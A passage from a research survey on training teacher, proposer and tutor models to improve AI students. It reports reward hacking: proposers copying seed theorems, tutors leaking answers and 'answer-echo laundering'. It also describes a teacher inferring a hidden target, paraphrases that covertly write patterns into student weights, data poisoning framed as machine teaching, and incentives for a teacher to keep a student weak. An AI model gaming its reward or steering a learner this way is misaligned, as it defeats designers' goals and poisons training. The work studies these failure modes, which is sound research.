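| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 10.8 | 64% | 56% | 34% |
| Proposer trained with SOAR | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70% | 37% | 21% |
| SOAR's promotion questions | 28.3 | 65% | 33% | 31% |

The proposer trained on the difficulty reward lost about 70% of its variety, while SOAR's proposers kept nearly all of theirs. This may be because SOAR rewards a group of questions as a whole, and a near-duplicate adds little to what a solver learns from the group. SOAR's proposers may also have moved less far from the original model because their reward is noisy. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

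The promotion questions were more useful than the difficulty-trained proposer's questions, even though two thirds of the promotion questions had wrong answers and most of the others had correct ones. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a solver stuck on hard problems, a coherent and varied set of questions matters more than correct answers. This fits the repair experiment with R-Zero's questions, in which making invalid questions valid raised the solver's score. But the two sets of questions differ in variety as well as correctness, and the researchers didn't retrain with corrected answers, which might have helped even more.

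The solver's reward may partly explain how wrong answers can help. It gives 120 points for matching the proposer's answer, but also 10 or 20 points for any answer in the required format. The solver therefore gets some signal even when the proposer's answer is wrong and the solver never matches it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained proposer's questions offered the same partial credit but helped less reliably.

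### Noise and cost

Each reward in SOAR depends on a few rare successes. With 64 test problems, one extra correct answer raises a copy's score by 1.6 percentage points, more than the 1-point average gain that triggers a promotion. If a trained copy has a 2% chance of solving each problem, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of 1.75 points, and averaging four copies reduces this to about 0.9. Differences between groups in any one round may therefore be mostly noise.

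The reward is signed, so its noise averages to zero over many rounds, but the proposer needs many rounds to learn from it. Promotion decisions are more reliable because they average 48 copies over three rounds, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.25 points if the errors are independent.

All 64 questions in a group share one reward, so a useless question gets the same credit as a useful one. Measuring each question separately would require far more training, and a full SOAR run of 200 rounds already trains 3,200 copies of the solver and occupies 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours.

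### Estimating the gain from two gradients

Accuracy is too coarse to show the effect of training on one question, but a model's loss changes slightly with every update. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) used these changes in an earlier method, *Montessori-Instruct*. They had a teacher model write about 10,000 instructions with responses, trained the student for one step on each example separately, and recorded the change in its loss on reference data. They then trained the teacher to prefer examples that had lowered the loss. A GPT-4 judge preferred a student taught by the trained teacher to one taught by the original teacher in 57% of comparisons, after adjustment for answer length.

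*CompassPlay* estimates the same effect without taking the step. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the solver's loss on solutions to the reference problems, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ its gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the proposed task. A small training step subtracts $\eta g$ from the solver's parameters $\theta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Expanding the reference loss around the current parameters gives

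$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} + O(\eta^2).$$

To first order, practice on the task therefore lowers the reference loss by $\eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$, which is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. The method computes the reference gradient once per round and compares it with each task's gradient, so every task gets its own reward.

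The inner product equals $\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the gradients. A proposer could increase it by writing tasks with larger gradients, even if those gradients pointed no closer to the reference direction. *CompassPlay* therefore uses only the cosine. For example, if $g_{\text{ref}} = (1, 0)$, a task with gradient $(0.9, 0.1)$ has an inner product of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.99. A task with gradient $(3, 4)$ has a larger inner product, 3, but a cosine of only 0.6, because most of its update goes in a direction that doesn't help with the reference problems.

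The cosine differs from the first-order gain because it ignores the size of the gradient. A task the solver has almost mastered may have a tiny gradient that points in exactly the right direction, and so get the highest reward for very little learning. The method limits this by rewarding only tasks that the solver answers correctly in some but not all attempts, so it still filters tasks by difficulty.

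In a single pair of runs, the cosine gave final averages of 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, while the inner product gave 56.0% and 45.2%. The inner product was ahead on mathematics for much of training, until about step 160 of 200.

### Results and costs in coding

The main comparison used the *Absolute Zero* training loop with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reference consisted of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, none of which appeared in the proposer's prompts. The scores below are averages over the last quarter of training.

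| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% | – |
| None; only the solver trains | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| *CompassPlay* | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

The gains over the difficulty reward are 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.65 on mathematics. Each score is an average over three runs. Based on the variation between runs, the standard error of the gain is roughly 0.4 points for coding and 1.8 for mathematics, so the coding gain is better established, though smaller.

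The reward in *CompassPlay* targeted mathematics from the start, because the reference problems were mathematical. The paper treats mathematics as a test outside the training domain because all the practice tasks were about code, but the coding gain is the more surprising result.

Some of the advantage also comes from extra computation. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, the improvement reward led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. At 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead on both.

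The gradient method needs much less compute than SOAR. A reimplementation of SOAR on the same system took 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds, about 11 times as much per round as *CompassPlay*. Most of the difference comes from SOAR's repeated training runs, so SOAR is likely to need more compute elsewhere too.

The accuracy comparison is much weaker evidence. The solver in the SOAR run ended at 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, below the untrained model. But this was a single run of 20 rounds, a tenth of the original number, and it differed from the original recipe in five ways, including the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The 256 questions in each round shared only two to four distinct reward values, so the proposer had little to learn from.

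There is also evidence for the gradient reward from software repair. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to insert bugs into real code repositories and then repair them. They based the reward for each valid bug on the cosine between the gradient of the resulting repair task and the average gradient on 100 reference tasks. With this reward, the model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software issues, compared with 47.4% to 48.8% with each of three difficulty-based rewards.

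The rewards also favoured different bugs. A reward for intermediate difficulty often selected bugs involving obscure library details, which the solver sometimes fixed by luck. The gradient reward favoured common mistakes, such as loops that stop one step early or arguments in the wrong order.

Some of these differences are small. The lead over the best difficulty reward is eight issues out of 500, and the cosine's lead over the inner product (50.4% to 49.4%) is five. Xiao and colleagues report only one score for each version.

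### A proposer that copies its reference

*CompassPlay* also used the gradient reward for theorem proving in Lean, where it had no outside set of solved problems. It adapted the self-play method of Bailey and colleagues by giving the proposer a theorem the solver had already proved, called the "seed", and asking for a related one. The reward was the cosine between the gradients on the new theorem's proof and the seed's proof, so the proposer's prompt contained the problem that defined its reward.

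The proposer learned to copy its seed theorems. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible theorems were near-copies of their seeds. A theorem counted as a near-copy if it and its seed shared more than 80% of the distinct tokens in the two statements. Under the difficulty reward, the rate had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. An audit of an earlier iteration found that 77.5% of the theorems were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing.

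Copying the seed theorem maximises the reward because an exact copy with the same proof has the same gradient as the seed, so their cosine similarity is 1. Changing a few names keeps the similarity close to 1. The difficulty filter doesn't block these copies, because the solver may have proved the seed once but still fail on most attempts, in which case a copy counts as suitably difficult.

The gradient estimate was accurate in this case. Training on a copy of a theorem is very effective at lowering the loss on that theorem's proof, which the solver had already found. The reward was for influence on the seed, but the designers wanted influence on theorems the solver couldn't yet prove. A more accurate measure of influence would also have rewarded copying.

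The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, $1 - J$, where $J$ is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.99 and $J = 0.95$ now gets about 0.05, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and $J = 0.3$ gets 0.28. With this factor, the copy rate stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150. Token overlap compares only wording, so a proposer might still learn to restate a seed in different terms.

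Despite the copying, the solver trained with the copying proposer had proved 3.1 more of the 3,323 target theorems than the solver trained with the difficulty reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115. The copying may have done less damage because the solver also attempted every unproved target directly in each iteration, so its progress didn't depend entirely on the proposer. Adding the novelty factor increased the lead to 13.6 theorems. Rewarding novelty alone left the solver 7.9 theorems behind.

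After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. With the combined reward, it reached 2,010 using 40% fewer GPU-hours. Progress is slow by that stage, so even a lead of 21 targets corresponds to many iterations. Each Lean result comes from one run, and another run could change the saving considerably. The difference in copy rates is probably too large to come from ordinary variation between runs.

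### Overfitting when the reference is hidden

One precaution is to keep the reference problems out of the teacher's prompt, as SOAR does. In early experiments, Sundaram and colleagues gave the teacher sample questions, and it often ended up copying them.

Using many reference problems also makes copying less rewarding. If 32 problems have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, the gradient of a copy of one problem has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{32}$ (about 0.18) with the average gradient. In the Lean experiment, the reference was a single theorem, so a copy scored 1.

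A teacher can learn to copy a reference it never sees, because the rewards carry information about it. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) asked a teacher model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles. They rewarded each paraphrase according to how far a student's loss on a 32-character identifier fell after the student trained on that paraphrase. The identifier never appeared in the prompts. After about 110 updates, the teacher was writing strings of zeros in the format of an identifier, and by about 210 it was writing the correct one. When the reference was Spanish stories, the teacher gradually stopped paraphrasing and began to write Spanish stories.

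SOAR's proposer receives far less information than the teacher in the identifier experiment, which trained on about 370,000 individually scored texts. In 200 rounds, the proposer gets 800 group rewards, each based on how many hard problems a few copies of the student solved. This coarse reward slows learning, but it probably also makes the hidden problems harder to reconstruct.

The same experiments give some reason to doubt the gradient shortcut. With one step of plain gradient descent, Thrush and colleagues' measure of influence reduces to an inner product of gradients, and a teacher trained on that version learned no part of the identifier. The teacher succeeded only when the calculation included Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the model doesn't move in the direction of the raw gradient. Xiao and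 colleagues train with a variant of Adam but score tasks by raw gradients, which may explain some of the gap between estimated and actual learning. *Optimsyn* (2026), which trains a model to write guidelines for generating questions, uses an estimate that accounts for the optimiser.

A teacher can also overfit without copying anything, by favouring whatever is common in the reference set. SOAR reduces this risk by drawing new reward problems each round and testing solvers on the held-out half. Its promotion questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which it never used for rewards. The share of hard problems solved in 32 attempts rose from 6.9% to 10.6% with questions from the MATH runs and to 12.0% with those from HARP. But new questions from the MATH-trained proposers gave 9.0%, no better than the 9.1% for proposers rewarded for difficulty, so SOAR's advantage on MATH didn't fully carry over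 to other problems.

The solver's score also depends on the number of reference tasks and how recently the reference gradient was calculated. Xiao and colleagues estimated the gradient twice from separate attempts at the same tasks. The correlation between the two estimates rose from 0.34 with 20 tasks to 0.61 with 100 and 0.74 with 200, while the solver's final score rose from 49.2% to 50.4% and 50.6%. Using the original gradient throughout, instead of recalculating it as the solver changed, lowered the score by 1.4 points.

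Some designers also restrict what the teacher may write. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) train teachers to rewrite web documents as training text for another model. They reward the text for its influence on a reference set, and also for good writing and faithfulness to the source document, which limits how far it can drift towards the reference set.

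They calculate influence in reverse, by training the student on the reference set and measuring how much its loss on the new text falls. To first order, this gives the same inner product, $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$, because swapping the two gradients doesn't change it. One round of training on the reference set can therefore be used to score every text.

Without such restrictions, a teacher may produce any text that has the rewarded effect. When Thrush and colleagues rewarded a teacher for reducing the size of a student's weights, its paraphrases turned into gibberish. But readable text can also have hidden effects. In another experiment, they trained a teacher to write paraphrases that changed a small patch of the student's weights so that the pattern of increases and decreases formed a scannable QR code. In a smaller version, which drew the number 67, the text still looked like ordinary paraphrases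 of Wikipedia.

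## Tutor models rewarded for a student's gain

A teacher can also talk to its student instead of choosing the student's training tasks. In this set-up, a tutor model discusses a problem with a simulated student, usually another language model that often gets the problem wrong. The student then takes a test, and the tutor's reward is the student's gain, which is the increase in its solve rate from before the conversation to after it. The aim is to build tutors for people, but the students are simulated because training takes thousands of conversations.

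The student's parameters usually stay frozen, so the conversation changes only the student's context, which is the text it reads before it answers. Every conversation starts with the same student, whose solve rate the designers have already measured, so the tutor can't earn reward by making the student forget and relearn. But the tutor can put an answer into the context as easily as an explanation.

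### Telling and teaching

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor on mathematics problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again with the whole conversation in its context. If the tutor had stated the answer, the student only had to copy it. A tutor that states the answer is rewarded for the student's success on that one problem but, like a proposer that copies its reference problems, teaches nothing that carries over to others.

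Suppose a student solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and solves a variant with different numbers just as often. One tutor tells the student the answer, and another explains the method.

| Tutor | Score on the same problem | Gain | Score on the variant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the answer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Explains the method | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the test repeats the problem, telling brings the higher reward. If the test uses the variant, explaining does.

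Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept the same-problem test and added a penalty. Language-model judges read each conversation, and the tutor's reward is the student's test score, minus $\lambda$ if any judge finds that the tutor leaked the answer or was unhelpful. In the example, a tutor that tells the student the answer then gets $1.0 - \lambda$ and one that explains gets 0.8, so $\lambda$ must be larger than 0.2 for explaining to get the higher reward. If the judges catch only half of the leaks, $\lambda$ must be larger than 0.4.

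| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the rate at which tutors leaked answers. Tutors with low penalties also leaked answers in fragments, for example by asking the student for "2+3". Larger penalties mostly reduced both the leaks and the students' gain. It is hard to say how much learning the students lost, because a copied answer raises the solve rate as much as one the student worked out.

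Another option is to reward the tutor's teaching instead of the student's result. In *PEARL* (2026), a judge model scores the finished conversation on several teaching criteria, and the tutor is trained on these scores. The reward then depends on how well the judge recognises good teaching.

### Changing the test

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, kept the student's gain as the reward but changed how they measured it. The title refers to a problem in education research: a student with too little help gets stuck, while one with too much help learns little because the tutor did the work. They set three conditions for the reward:

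- The test uses a variant of the problem. After a conversation about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the student has to find the sum for 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so the student has to apply the method again.
- The student sees only its own side of the conversation during the test. The system replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". Otherwise, the student could use the tutor's worked solution as a template and just change the numbers.
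- Telling has a cost. If a judge model finds that the tutor handed over the solution or made a factual error, the tutor's reward is −0.2, whatever the student's gain.

The third condition is included because the other two only prevent the tutor from raising its reward by giving answers. If giving answers doesn't also lower the reward, training won't discourage a model that already tends to do it.

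If a conversation passes the judge's checks and the student improves, the reward is

$$\frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}},$$

reduced somewhat if the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long. Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the student's solve rates on the variant before and after the conversation. In the earlier example, the tutor that explains gets $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The tutor that tells would get 0.125, but the judge's finding reduces this to −0.2.

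Hiding the tutor's messages during the test leaves a loophole, because the tutor can state the answer and have the student repeat it in a message that stays visible. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development and named it "answer-echo laundering". The judge's instructions now require it to fail any conversation in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

### What happens without each condition

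The researchers removed each condition in turn from the training of a 4-billion-parameter tutor. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's at the same point in a recorded conversation.

| Training | Gain on the variant | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
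| No judge | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's messages left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the judge, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, but its students did almost as well on the variant. The simulated student was therefore unlike the one in the worked example, who was assumed to do much worse on a variant after being told the answer. Macina and colleagues explain that the simulated student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. An untrained tutor that handed over the solution in 93% of conversations still produced a gain of 0.14, so the student seems to benefit a good deal from its own attempts. Macina and colleagues conclude that a reward for learning gain can't by itself separate teaching from giving away the answer.

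They credit the judge with controlling how often the tutor tells the student the answer, but the choice of test seems to matter too. When the test repeated the tutored problem, handovers rose from 31% to 47% even though the judge was still in place. A likely reason is that the student could again get full marks with an answer it had already written down.

The low figure for visible messages is misleading because 27% of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty. The tutor's private reasoning had used up the length limit, and an empty message can't reveal anything. So the experiment provides little evidence about how hiding the messages affects telling.

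The full method also worked for larger tutors, though unevenly. One 14-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in 98% of conversations before training and 32% after. A 27-billion-parameter model stayed at 9%, while its students' gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

Macina and colleagues also classified what the largest tutor did in simulated replays of real tutoring sessions, with a different model as the student. Supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2% of its moves, and explaining from 18.5% to 3.9%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify a step from 9.0% to 21.8%.

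The judge penalises many forms of answering and explaining, but justification isn't part of the reward, so Macina and colleagues describe the increase as something the tutor discovered. The reward may not be the only cause, because the tutor's training instructions included the claim that students remember best what they put "into their own words". The habit persisted without those instructions in the replays, which used a plainer prompt.

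After training, the tutor stopped asking the student to work alone, which is a useful teaching move. Human tutors often withdraw their help over several problems, but this tutor's episode ends after one problem, before independent practice can help the student. The tutor can plan ahead within a conversation, but it doesn't take the student's later work into account.

Macina and colleagues caution that a tutor trained with one frozen student may overfit to that student's particular mistakes. A language model used as the student also lacks a person's working memory, emotions and developmental misconceptions. The comparison of conditions used one random seed and one model size, so it doesn't establish that all three conditions are necessary.

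### Students who need different kinds of help

In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor with several types of student. In each episode, the tutor solves the problem privately, then talks to the student for up to ten turns. The student then attempts the same problem again. The reward is the student's solve rate with the conversation in its context minus its solve rate without it.

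A checker blocks any message that contains the final answer, to prevent the tutor from simply giving it away. The student never sees a blocked message, so that message can't contribute to the reward. But the rule covers only the final answer, so in the prime-factor problem a tutor could still list 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and leave only the addition to the student. The judge in *The Assistance Dilemma* has instructions to reject a conversation like that.

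A second checker creates the student types. One type wants feedback on its latest attempt, while another wants to compare two approaches. If a message doesn't suit the student, the tutor gets a scripted complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan, and has to work out what the student needs. Xu and colleagues added this checker because students that were only prompted to have a preference often kept solving the problem when the help didn't match that preference.

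An 8-billion-parameter tutor was trained on four types of student, including one with no preference, and tested on those and three new types. The students solved 36% of the test problems without help.

| Tutor | Student accuracy, all seven types | Messages that passed both checks | Gain from one accepted message (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6% | 44.6% | 4.1 |
| Trained on the student with no preference | 52.0% | 32.9% | 10.6 |
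| Trained only on the student that wants subgoals | 68.2% | 54.7% | 23.4 |
| Trained on four types | 69.0% | 57.4% | 24.7 |

The tutor learned to adapt. Its messages passed the checks more often for five of the six preferences, including two that were new to it. For the sixth, where a student wanted to see a single step demonstrated, the rate fell from 25.7% to 21.3%. The gain from an accepted message also grew sixfold, so much of the improvement came from more useful messages, not just better matching to preferences.

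A tutor trained only on the student that wants each subgoal explained did almost as well on average as one trained on four types of student. Training on four types helped more with the three new types, where students reached 65.1% compared with 59.9%. The benefit of training also carried over to other student models. With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, accuracy rose from 37.5% with the untrained tutor to 53.5% with the trained one.

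Language models that haven't been trained to tutor already have some ability to work out what a learner is missing. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models a learner's route through a network of points and let them reveal one connection to the learner. Most models chose as if they had inferred which connections the learner didn't know. Prompting them to list the likely gaps first didn't reliably improve their choices, although the same exercise had helped people.

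Xu and colleagues also tried penalising the tutor for messages that failed either check. A penalty of 0.25 made no difference to student accuracy, and a penalty of 0.5 lowered it to 57.5%. In Sherpa, a leaked answer never reaches the student, so telling already wastes a turn, and a further penalty may mainly discourage the tutor from trying different kinds of help. The finding that tutors need a penalty for telling came from a system that treats leaked answers differently, so the two results may not conflict.

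### Evidence from people

No trial appears to have tested whether a tutor trained on a simulated student's gain helps people learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, ranks evidence from the quality of single replies at the bottom to human learning and transfer at the top. The human studies of these tutors are near the bottom. Xu and colleagues did not test any learners, but asked 96 high school teachers to compare single replies from the trained and untrained tutors. Leaving out ties, the teachers preferred the trained tutor 79.6% of the time.

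It is also uncertain how well the simulated students represent real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that hardly any work has checked this thoroughly. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the simulation by training a model on real chess players' records. The model predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate the player.

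After reading a tutor's explanation, the simulated player switched to the recommended move 91% of the time. A language model wrote the study's chess explanations, and the correct response was the move a chess engine recommended. The simulated player may therefore be easier to teach than a real one, and the figure doesn't show that real players would respond the same way.

Yang and colleagues then rewarded a chess tutor for how much the simulated player's move improved after an explanation. Eight competitive players rated the tutors' explanations and found no misleading error in 90.5% of this tutor's responses, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before reinforcement learning and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But this tutor's reward also penalized misdescribing the board, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a more realistic student. The players only rated the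 explanations, and the evaluation didn't test whether they learned from them.

The closest evidence about learning comes from a trial of a system that chose practice problems. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, analyses results from 770 high school students in Taipei who took a five-month Python course. For half the students, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery and learning speed, simulated many sequences of problems, and assigned the first problem of the best sequence. The others followed a fixed order from easy to hard. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI.

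The trial is evidence that planning with a simulated learner can help real ones. Both groups used the same chatbot, which the researchers had prompted rather than trained on students' gains, so the trial didn't test conversational tutors trained that way. Chung and colleagues also found signs that students benefited because they were more engaged, an effect that a frozen language model tested on one problem can't reproduce.

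## When influencing a learner is the objective: teaching, exploiting and poisoning

A tutor can earn reward by explaining a method or by dictating an answer, since both change what the student does next. The same is true of teachers that influence students by building tasks. Because a teacher's job is to change the student, we should judge it by how the student changes and what the teacher's reward depends on, rather than by whether it influences the student at all.

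### Four outcomes

The standard for judging a teacher has to come from outside its reward. Matiisen and colleagues give one: the student should succeed on a final task after as few training steps as possible. Judged by what the designer wants the student to learn, a teacher's work can have four outcomes:

- Teaching means that the teacher's tasks make the student better at what its designer wants it to do. SOAR's questions qualify, because solvers that practised on them solved more of the hard problems that the proposer's reward never covered.
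- A degenerate curriculum earns the teacher reward but teaches the student little or nothing. The Lean proposer that copied theorems the solver had already proved produced one.
- Exploiting means that the teacher's reward depends on the student staying weak. In the car-racing game, simple tracks earned the teacher regret only as long as the protagonist couldn't drive them well.
- Poisoning means that the teacher steers the student to a target that the student's designer did not want. The paraphrases that drew a QR code in a student's weights would count if they had been slipped into someone else's training data, but in that experiment the researchers chose the target themselves.

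The racing tracks also taught the protagonist very little, so exploiting and a degenerate curriculum can occur together. They can be told apart by what would happen to the teacher's reward if the student became as good as it could be. The racing teacher's regret would disappear. A teacher rewarded for difficulty that sets coin-flip questions would keep its full reward, so it produces a degenerate curriculum without exploiting the student.

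The distinction affects which repairs can work. Imitation helped the racing protagonist because it closed the gap the teacher was rewarded for. It would not help with coin flips, which need a better filter or a different reward. None of these repairs addresses poisoning, where the student may learn quickly and well but learns the wrong thing.

The racing teacher exploited its student without planning to. A far-sighted teacher could have a reason to keep the gap open.

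### What a far-sighted teacher would earn

Suppose a teacher rewarded for regret has two rounds left with a student and discounts the second by a factor of 0.9. Level X has a regret of 0.5, and practicing it teaches the student everything, so no level has any regret afterwards. Level Y has a regret of 0.4 and teaches nothing.

| Choices | Round 1 | Round 2, after discounting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
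| X, then either level | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y, then Y | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Y, then X | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

A myopic teacher picks X, and the student learns. A far-sighted teacher starts with Y, because even repeating Y brings 0.76, compared with 0.5 for X. Its best plan is to save X for the last round, when the student's improvement can no longer reduce its future reward. If training has no fixed end, choosing Y forever is worth $0.4/(1-0.9) = 4$, and the student never learns.

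A little foresight is enough to produce this result. With a discount factor $g$, starting with Y and ending with X is better than starting with X whenever $0.4 + 0.5g > 0.5$, or $g > 0.2$.

The incentive can reverse if strengthening the student gives the teacher new sources of regret. Suppose that learning from X makes a harder level worthwhile, with regret $R$. Choosing X and then the harder level gives the teacher $0.5 + 0.9R$, which is more than 0.85 when $R$ is above about 0.39. Dennis and colleagues expect this kind of progression, but the harder level has regret only if the antagonist can already solve it.

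If harder tasks run out, a difficulty reward of $1-p$ likewise favours a student that stays weak. With a reward of $p(1-p)$, the teacher gains by raising a student's solve rate from 10% to 50%, and loses from further progress. A far-sighted teacher with this reward would raise the solve rate to 50% and then try to hold it there.

A teacher that is rewarded for a student's gains but not penalized for losses earns nothing unless the student improves. Its best plan may still be to alternate useful practice with tasks that undo the improvement.

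Of these rewards, measured improvement gives a far-sighted teacher the best incentives, as long as gains and losses both count and the reference tasks don't change. Level Y again earns nothing, X earns its full value, and discounting favours X sooner rather than later. The teacher never benefits from a student that stays weak on the reference tasks.

The same reward can discourage good teaching if the reference changes every round. Suppose a tutor helps a student with two similar problems, and the student initially solves each 20% of the time. If the tutor teaches a general method, the solve rate on both rises to 80%. The tutor gains 0.6 on the first problem but at most 0.2 on the second, because the student already solves it 80% of the time. If the tutor instead gives hints that work only for the current problem, it can gain 0.6 both times. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are at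 most 0.78 for the method and 1.14 for the hints.

Measuring both problems every round would correct this. The method would bring an average gain of 0.6 in the first round alone, while the hints would bring 0.3 in each round, or 0.57 in total after discounting. The tutor models trained so far avoid the problem differently, because each conversation starts with the same frozen student. The problem could appear in a tutor trained to work with one student for a whole course.

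All of this is an analysis of incentives. A trained teacher might never discover the plan that would earn it the most.

### Teachers trained over a student's lifetime

Most experiments that train a teacher over students' whole training runs have used rewards that penalize the teacher for having a weak student. Under Narvekar and Stone's penalty for training time, for example, assigning a useless level only lowers the teacher's reward.

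Lewandowski and colleagues also tested their teacher outside curriculum learning, by letting it control the size of a student's parameter updates. They trained it on artificial classification problems, then tested it on new students that classified images. These students learned faster than with the best constant setting on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the constant setting was better on CIFAR-10. A lifetime teacher can therefore learn a strategy that helps students it wasn't trained on, at least when they resemble those it was trained on.

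*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) trains a series of students, each from start to finish. The teacher intervenes in each student's environment, and adjusts its own decision rule before the next student begins. Not every student has to end up with an acceptable policy, since the early ones partly serve as practice for the teacher.

With people as students, Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, chose an objective that makes forgetting expensive. Their system picks flashcards, and its objective is

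$$f = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_i(t),$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the probability that the learner can recall item $i$ after step $t$, $n$ is the number of items and $T$ the number of steps. If recall of a word goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and back to 0.8, those three steps contribute 1.8 to the sum, compared with 2.4 for a word that stays at 0.8. A teacher rewarded for absolute progress would prefer the first word.

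The system chooses one card at a time, using a model of memory to estimate how each card would affect recall over the rest of the session. Because it is a fixed algorithm, the experiment tests the objective but not what a trained teacher would do with it. People learning German words had an average gain of 0.57, compared with 0.46 to 0.49 under three simpler schedules, though the lead over the best of these could be chance ($p = 0.065$). People learning to recognise animal species had a gain of 0.48, compared with 0.41 under the best alternative, a much clearer difference ($p = 0.0017$).

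*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that lifetime training can help or harm a learner. A learner practises a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, while a second agent adds extra numbers to what the learner observes. The second agent can't change the task or its rewards, and it can't see the learner's actions or parameters. It updates its policy only after a learner's training has finished, so it learns from its effect on the whole run. Pole balancing required training more than eight million learners, which took about two hours on one graphics processor.

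The second agent's objective was the learner's average reward during training, multiplied by either +1 or −1. It found messages that helped learners when the sign was positive and messages that interfered with what they had learned when it was negative. Lu and colleagues compared this agent with an existing type of adversary that trains alongside the learner and disturbs the task with physical forces. The learner eventually overcame that adversary, which may show the value of optimising over a whole training run, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

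None of these experiments rewarded a teacher for regret or difficulty over a student's lifetime, and a limited search found no others that did. The prediction that such a teacher would hold its student back is still untested.

### One problem with good and bad targets

The theory of machine teaching explains why the same kind of agent can help or harm. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines the task as finding the best training set for making a given learning algorithm produce a given target model. This reverses ordinary machine learning, which starts with data and finds a model.

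*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how few examples a student can need when a teacher chooses them. The student has to learn a threshold between 0 and 1, with negative examples below it and positive examples above. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, the student needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about ten if it can choose which points to have labelled. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two, one just below it and one just above.

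In general, the teacher solves

$$\min_{D}\; \text{risk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{cost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = A(D),$$

where $D$ is the training data, $A$ the student's learning algorithm and $\hat\theta$ the model that the student ends up with. The risk measures how far that model is from what the teacher wants, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the cost of teaching. The formula is the same whether the target is good or bad for the student.

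*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) applies this formulation to attackers who tamper with training data, describing "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker". The attacker's target replaces the educational goal, and the cost measures how much of the original data the attacker changes.

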